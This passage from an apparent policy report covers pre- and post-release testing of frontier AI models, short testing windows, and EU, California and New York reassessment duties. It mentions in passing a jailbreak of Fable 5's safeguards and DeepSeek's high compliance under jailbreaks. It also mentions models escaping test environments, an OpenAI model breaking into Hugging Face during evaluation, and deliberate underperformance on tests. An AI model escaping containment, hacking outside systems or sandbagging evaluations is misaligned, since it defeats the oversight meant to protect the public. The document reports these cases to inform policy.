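CAISI tested the original safeguards and a strengthened version, as Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*. Anthropic says that Amazon's technique now fails about 99% of the time, and that the answers it still gets either contain public information or give an attacker no meaningful help. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI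 Models* reports that, with the new filters, some routine coding tasks would temporarily go to the weaker Opus 4.8.

Amazon's discovery and the government's response to it forced Anthropic to act. CAISI's tests then helped show officials that the repair worked. According to Anthropic, CAISI described the new safeguards as "extraordinarily strong". The tests measured how well Fable 5's safeguards worked and did not remeasure its hacking ability, which Anthropic already knew to be high.

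SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* criticises the government for improvising. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to bar foreign users, and officials had raised their concerns through informal talks. SecureBio argues that a similar response to a biological danger would be riskier, because a model's biological ability is harder to measure and there is less agreement on what level counts as dangerous. As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised the government access to models and safeguards before release.

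CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, have had no visible effect on the company's decisions. In 2025, CAISI compared three released DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests. Under a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In May 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights anyone can download, and judged it to be about eight months behind the leading American models and close to GPT-5. DeepSeek had presented it as roughly equal to newer models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI has a political agenda and cites an independent index in which the gap is steadier than in CAISI's results.

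Even a developer that accepts such findings can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The results can still affect other companies, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI both consider less protected rivals when deciding how much protection their own models need. AISI's July 2026 tests of the hacking skills of GLM-5.2, another open model, are relevant for the same reason. According to Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, AISI estimated that Chinese developers were six to ten months behind in 2025 but only about four months behind in some cases by July. CAISI's figure of eight months covers a different model and also includes mathematics, science and reasoning, so the two estimates don't directly conflict.

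### Short testing windows and dependence on the developer

Before a release, outside testers may have only days with a model. Axios reports that they often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Suppose that four groups share a connection that can process 5 million tokens a minute, and that one group wants to run 100 hacking tasks five times each, using 50 million tokens per attempt. The group needs 25 billion tokens, which would take about three and a half days if it had the connection to itself, but about two weeks with a quarter of the capacity.

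The group could finish in about 17 hours by cutting the budget to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. But a cap that low would lead it to underestimate the newest models most, as AISI found. The developer should publish the limits it set for outside testers alongside their results, so that readers can judge whether a low score came from a weak model or from the limits on the test.

Outside testers have more time after a release, and they don't need the developer's help. In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a safety group based in Beijing, ran 34 tests of how a new DeepSeek model behaved. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that Fangcun used the public interface and received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. A group working this independently has to pay for its own testing and can't ask for a helpful-only model.

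Groups that want deeper access depend on developers' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that outside testers "have to stay on their good side". He thinks testing windows are short and access is limited because companies cooperate voluntarily. SecureBio also says that companies often choose what outsiders may test and don't have to act on the results.

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's entire review of the Opus 4.6 evidence or removed sensitive details from it, but it removed nothing, and METR published its criticism. Anthropic had also let METR tell people throughout that the review was under way, so people would have noticed a veto. METR wants to limit the company's control to redactions in future. Until then, outsiders can partly protect themselves by announcing each review when it starts, because readers can then draw their own conclusions if no report appears.

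### The argument for testing earlier

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that testing just before release comes too late for some of the worst risks. While a model is still secret, someone could steal its weights, an employee could misuse it, or it could act against its operators. A company can end public access or stop its own staff from using a model, but the weights can be stolen for as long as they exist. METR therefore wants companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test for dangerous ones at least before staff use it widely.

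After the Hugging Face breach, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote that release was "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable model with bad aims would already cause harm during training or internal tests. The breach happened during an evaluation, which supports his point about timing but also shows that earlier tests need strong containment. Chan thinks earlier testing and better containment would both help, but doubts that people can reliably contain a system much smarter than they are.

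Early tests can't replace later ones, because the model keeps changing. The early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, but the version partners received was far stronger. Attackers also keep improving their methods after a release, as the Fable 5 jailbreak showed. METR regards pre-release testing as probably necessary, but not sufficient.

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 report describes a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that the company intends to use only internally. Without a public release, outsiders can test the model only if Anthropic gives them access.

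For models that do reach the public, outsiders could divide the work by the access each task requires. They could spend their few days before release testing the helpful-only version and reading internal evidence, and leave much of the search for jailbreaks until they can use the public version. This would be reasonable for a model that its developer can quickly restrict, as long as the developer has already tested the safeguards thoroughly. It would be a mistake for a model with downloadable weights, because the developer couldn't withdraw the copies if later tests went badly.

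## What laws and codes require after clearance

Laws are starting to require some of the access and reporting that outside testers have had to ask for. The most important once a model is on sale are the European Union's AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York's RAISE Act. Only the European code goes into detail about how to test a model. The two American laws mostly require developers to write, publish and follow their own rules.

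| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| What triggers a new assessment or report | A release, or a material change in the model, its use or the evidence about its risks | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | Broadly as in California |
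| Regular renewal | Every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Broadly as in California |
| What a developer may skip | Earlier work that is still valid, and outside testing of "similarly safe or safer" models | Any test that its own framework doesn't promise | Broadly as in California, unless the regulator adds rules |
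| Who can check | The EU's AI Office | The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services | The Department of Financial Services |

### The EU: assessment for as long as a model is on sale

The AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet those duties. Mätzler points out in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a company that doesn't sign has to comply some other way. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that deals with dangerous capabilities.

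The Code requires two levels of testing. A developer must complete a full assessment before putting a model on the EU market, which means identifying the risks, testing for them, deciding whether they are acceptable and adding protections if they aren't. The developer must also run lighter tests at set points throughout the model's life. These can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. If the results are worrying, the developer has to investigate further or repeat the full assessment.

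The developer chooses the points for the lighter tests and justifies them in its safety framework. The Code suggests basing them on time, training compute, stages of development, user access, computing power in use, or new tools. Developers could therefore combine deadlines with events, an approach that company policies have mostly abandoned, but the Code doesn't require them to. If a developer chose widely spaced points, it would be up to the AI Office, which receives the unredacted framework, to object.

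Before release, the developer also sends the AI Office a *model report*, which explains why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would stop holding. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The Code's examples are:

- One of the conditions listed in the report has come about.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or tools have changed materially, for instance through further training or a larger computing budget.
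- People are using the model in materially different ways.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- Test methods have improved materially, or there are other signs that the earlier assessment was materially wrong.

The last example can apply to a model that nobody has altered. If a developer cleared a model as below the hacking threshold based on tests capped at 2.5 million tokens, AISI's finding that models complete much longer tasks with 50 million tokens would be a good reason to reopen that clearance. Company policies seldom have an equivalent, since most of their triggers depend on the developer changing something.

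A developer that deliberately alters a model in a way that calls for an update must finish both the update and the full assessment behind it before customers get the new version. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to act after learning of the problem.

### How often the six-month rule applies

A developer must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market. The update must be based on a full assessment, so the requirement is stricter as written than Anthropic's voluntary risk reports, in which an old result can appear several times in a row. However, the developer doesn't have to redo any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate, so it can also reuse an old score if it can justify doing so.

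The six-month update isn't required in three situations:

- The model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer than an assessed one for every risk.

Because of the first exception, a developer that clears a model and does not change it has no recurring deadline. It must still monitor the model and respond to any of the events listed above that it notices.

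The rule may also have little effect on companies that release models quickly. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 within about three months each, so neither remained its strongest Mythos model for six months. The Code covers a developer's "most capable models", and the plural might include a recent predecessor, but the Code doesn't specify how many models it covers.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

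The Code allows an argument like the one Anthropic used for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. If a new model is about as safe as one that has been through the full process, or safer, the developer can skip independent outside testing for the risk in question. The developer also needn't give outside evaluators free access after release, and may not have to publish a summary of the report. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives the smaller models similar protections, it can put most of its effort into Opus.

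To use this exemption, a developer has to meet three conditions:

- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on up-to-date, lightweight tests of both general and dangerous abilities, apart from a negligible margin. The developer can ignore minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- It knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would foreseeably make the risk materially higher.

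Opus 5 would have been a difficult case because it matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on several automated biology tests. Anthropic could have called these gains minor, but the Code also requires a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error, and a software update alone had reversed the order of the two models' virology scores.

The third condition would have been harder to meet, because Anthropic gave Opus 5 narrower biological safeguards than the Mythos 5 generation. A model with narrower safeguards answers more requests, which makes it riskier than an equally capable model with broader ones. Sonnet 5 fits the exemption better, since it had the same standard of protection as Opus 4.8 and Anthropic judged the two about equally capable.

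The reference model must normally have completed the full process itself, and the AI Office must have its report. This seems to prevent a developer from clearing a model by comparison with one that was itself cleared by comparison. Models released before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as references without a report. If a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the full process for the model it cleared.

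### How hard developers must test, and who else can

The Code's standard for full evaluations addresses several weaknesses that make low scores unreliable. Testers must try at least as hard as the attackers they are worried about, using methods such as fine-tuning, better tools and more computing power. They must also guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations and calls for enough computing power to repeat runs.

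Developers must report the risk both with safeguards in place and with the model's full ability drawn out, much as Bowen and colleagues recommended. They must also define at least one risk tier that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no hacking level above Astra's, so OpenAI would need a higher one in the framework it uses for EU compliance.

Unless an exemption applies, independent outside evaluators must test the model before release, and they must have adequate time and access. Many testers now get a few days, so four working weeks for testing would be a large improvement. A developer can proceed without outside evaluators if it searches for them early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

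After release, this part of the Code requires the developer to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, that version's reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer can't hold back their findings for more than 30 business days unless publishing them would make the risk materially worse. An evaluator working under these terms wouldn't face the possible veto that METR had to accept when it reviewed the evidence on Opus 4.6.

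### European enforcement so far

The AI Office can now demand documents, get access to models to run its own tests and require a company to reduce a risk. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Some were about outside evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

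On 6 November, the European Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that companies had reported incidents but that her staff lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She called information requests the first step and said formal investigations were possible.

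Staffing may limit how closely the EU AI Office can check. A report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter expected it to cover 5 to 15 companies. In a statement the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they warn that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ mark within a few years and want the Commission to narrow the scope to the most advanced ones. Otherwise, the office's small staff would have to read reports on many models that pose little new risk.

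Lawfare also notes that an EU plan to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems doesn't directly affect these powers, because it concerns a different part of the Act.

The public will learn less than the AI Office does. Companies publish only summaries of their model reports, with sensitive material removed, and only when a summary is needed to assess or reduce the risk. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether a developer retested a model or relied on an exemption.

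### California: developers must follow their own rules

SB 53 applies most strictly to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenues above $500 million. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill lists two main duties. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A large developer's report must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders were involved.

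The law leaves most of the details to developers. They must explain in their frameworks how they set and test thresholds, whether they use outside evaluators, and how they decide that a model is "substantially modified". A developer could therefore define that term so narrowly that few updates count. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, but they don't have to retest their models as part of that review.

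Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they propose. This is the closest SB 53 comes to setting a testing schedule, and it covers models that developers may never release to the public. But the requirement is to summarise assessments, and each company's framework determines how often it carries them out. From January 2027, the office must report to the legislature every year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

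The law firm Goodwin (2025) explains that a catastrophic risk in SB 53 means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's own threshold for severe harm is far higher, so a test that rules out severe harm by OpenAI's definition doesn't necessarily rule out a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

California doesn't require anyone outside the company to check the results. ZwillGen, another law firm, notes that SB 53 left out the annual third-party audits in SB 1047, the stricter bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. They regulate who may carry out audits but don't require developers to commission one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Some developers may still choose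 to have one, because an audit can help limit their legal liability.

SB 53 didn't cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), and California instead sued OpenAI under older law on 16 November. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*). A win for the state would make careless testing more expensive. Developers could respond by isolating their tests better or by running fewer of them, and SB 53 sets no minimum.

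### New York's amended act

New York's original RAISE Act differed considerably from California's SB 53. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The version she signed in March 2026 is much closer to SB 53, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. It also defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

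From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish and follow a framework, file disclosures, and report safety incidents. Davis Polk describes two tiers of duties, with the heavier tier applying to large developers.

New York's law may differ from California's mainly in its regulator. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules as well as enforce them. It might define terms that California leaves to the companies, such as what counts as a substantial modification. Until it does, New York requires little more of a company that already complies with SB 53.

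### No federal law overrides the states

By the end of November 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding state AI rules. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state rules in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that would treat some state rules as overridden. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute.

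The bill most likely to matter is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which is most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover. In November, Trahan proposed a change that would preserve state laws that are more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she hasn't released the full text.

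Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues still expect the states to move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

### One update under all three sets of rules

Suppose a large developer releases its strongest model on 15 September 2026. It has cleared the model in biology with safeguards and found it below the threshold for automated AI research. Four months later, on 15 January 2027, the developer wants to release an update that is better at using tools, can run code for hours and has a larger token budget.

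**European Union.** The Code's examples of a material change include further training, additional tools and more computing power when the model runs. If the changes are large enough to undermine the September report, the developer must finish a new full assessment before the update goes on sale. For AI research, it would need new capability tests, because long sessions with tools could take the model over the threshold. For biology, it would have to attack the safeguards again to see whether they still work when the model can search and calculate for itself, and check that the model hasn't reached the next tier.

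The developer could reuse parts of the September assessment that are still valid, such as its description of how an attack might unfold. It would need independent evaluators again, unless it had already assessed a stronger model with similar protections. To give the evaluators 20 business days, the developer would have to send them the update by 18 December, or earlier to allow for holidays. The AI Office must have access to the new report by the time the update goes on sale or within five business days after the developer approves it, whichever is sooner.

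If the developer instead decides that the improvement isn't material, it could release the update after lighter tests. A new report would still be due by 15 March, because the exemption for unchanged models applies only if abilities and tools haven't changed, and even a modest improvement counts as a change.

Under California's SB 53, the developer would check whether the update makes the model "substantially modified" as its own framework defines the term. If it does, the developer must publish a transparency report by the time of release, including the results of any assessments its framework calls for. If it doesn't, the law requires no new transparency report. If staff had been using the update internally and the company had assessed the risk, its next summary to the Office of Emergency Services would have to cover that assessment.

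New York's RAISE Act would have been in force for two weeks when the developer released the update, and much the same report should satisfy it. If the developer had released the update in December, New York would have required nothing.

The requirements therefore depend largely on whether a change counts as "material" in Europe or "substantial" in California. The developer judges this first, but in Europe a regulator can ask for the evidence and run its own tests on the model.

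### How companies turn the duties into frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate document for legal purposes. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, covers SB 53 and the EU Code. In it, the company promises to assess each new model in four areas (hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control) and assign it a tier from one to three in each. Each tier requires specific protections.

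The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleges that OpenAI then broke its promise three times. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra give no tiers. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law. It did publish extensive results under its Preparedness Framework, so for hacking and biology the complaint is mostly about how OpenAI presented them. The complaint is more serious for loss of control, because the framework has no category that could substitute for the missing assessment.

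The penalty under SB 53 is up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of a delayed launch. The law may also discourage developers from making specific commitments. California can enforce what a company promises in its framework, so a developer that commits to precise tests and dates takes on more legal risk than one that writes in general terms. Before the law, developers that missed their own deadlines lost only some credibility.

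Anthropic sets out its legal duties and its voluntary promises in separate documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers SB 53 and other regulations, lists capability tiers and the protections that match each one. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary, contains the promise of regular risk reports. Missing a report would break SB 53 only if the compliance framework contained the same promise.

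### Proposals for stronger duties

In August 2026, in response to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI proposed amending SB 53 so that developers must monitor models during training and evaluation for signs that they could break into other companies' systems (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The amendment would fill the gap that the breach exposed, but it wouldn't require more capability tests. In September, Newsom went further with an executive order to consider placing independent verifiers inside AI companies. These verifiers could see which tests a developer had decided not to run, information that no published report includes.

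US Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined the most detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in November. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

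The wait would guarantee time to test a model before its developer relies on it internally, which none of the three current instruments does. Its length seems realistic, since METR took nine weeks to review the evidence on Opus 4.6, slightly more than 60 days but less than 90. The wait would achieve little, though, if outsiders had no access during it, or if the developer could decide for itself that a new model wasn't "much stronger".

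David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large developers can indeed pay for evaluators and withstand delays more easily than a new competitor can. Limiting the duties to the most advanced models would partly answer this objection. The FRONTIER Act does this by covering only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

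Industry groups object more to having many sets of rules than to testing itself. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance opposed California's auditor laws because they would add a state standard while national and international ones were still developing. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue due to faster AI adoption. That figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

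The complaint about duplication is partly justified, since a developer may have to describe the same test to three regulators who each define risk differently. But it can largely use the same tests for all three, and a company that meets the EU Code will already have done most of what the two states require.

International promises are weaker than any of these laws. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.
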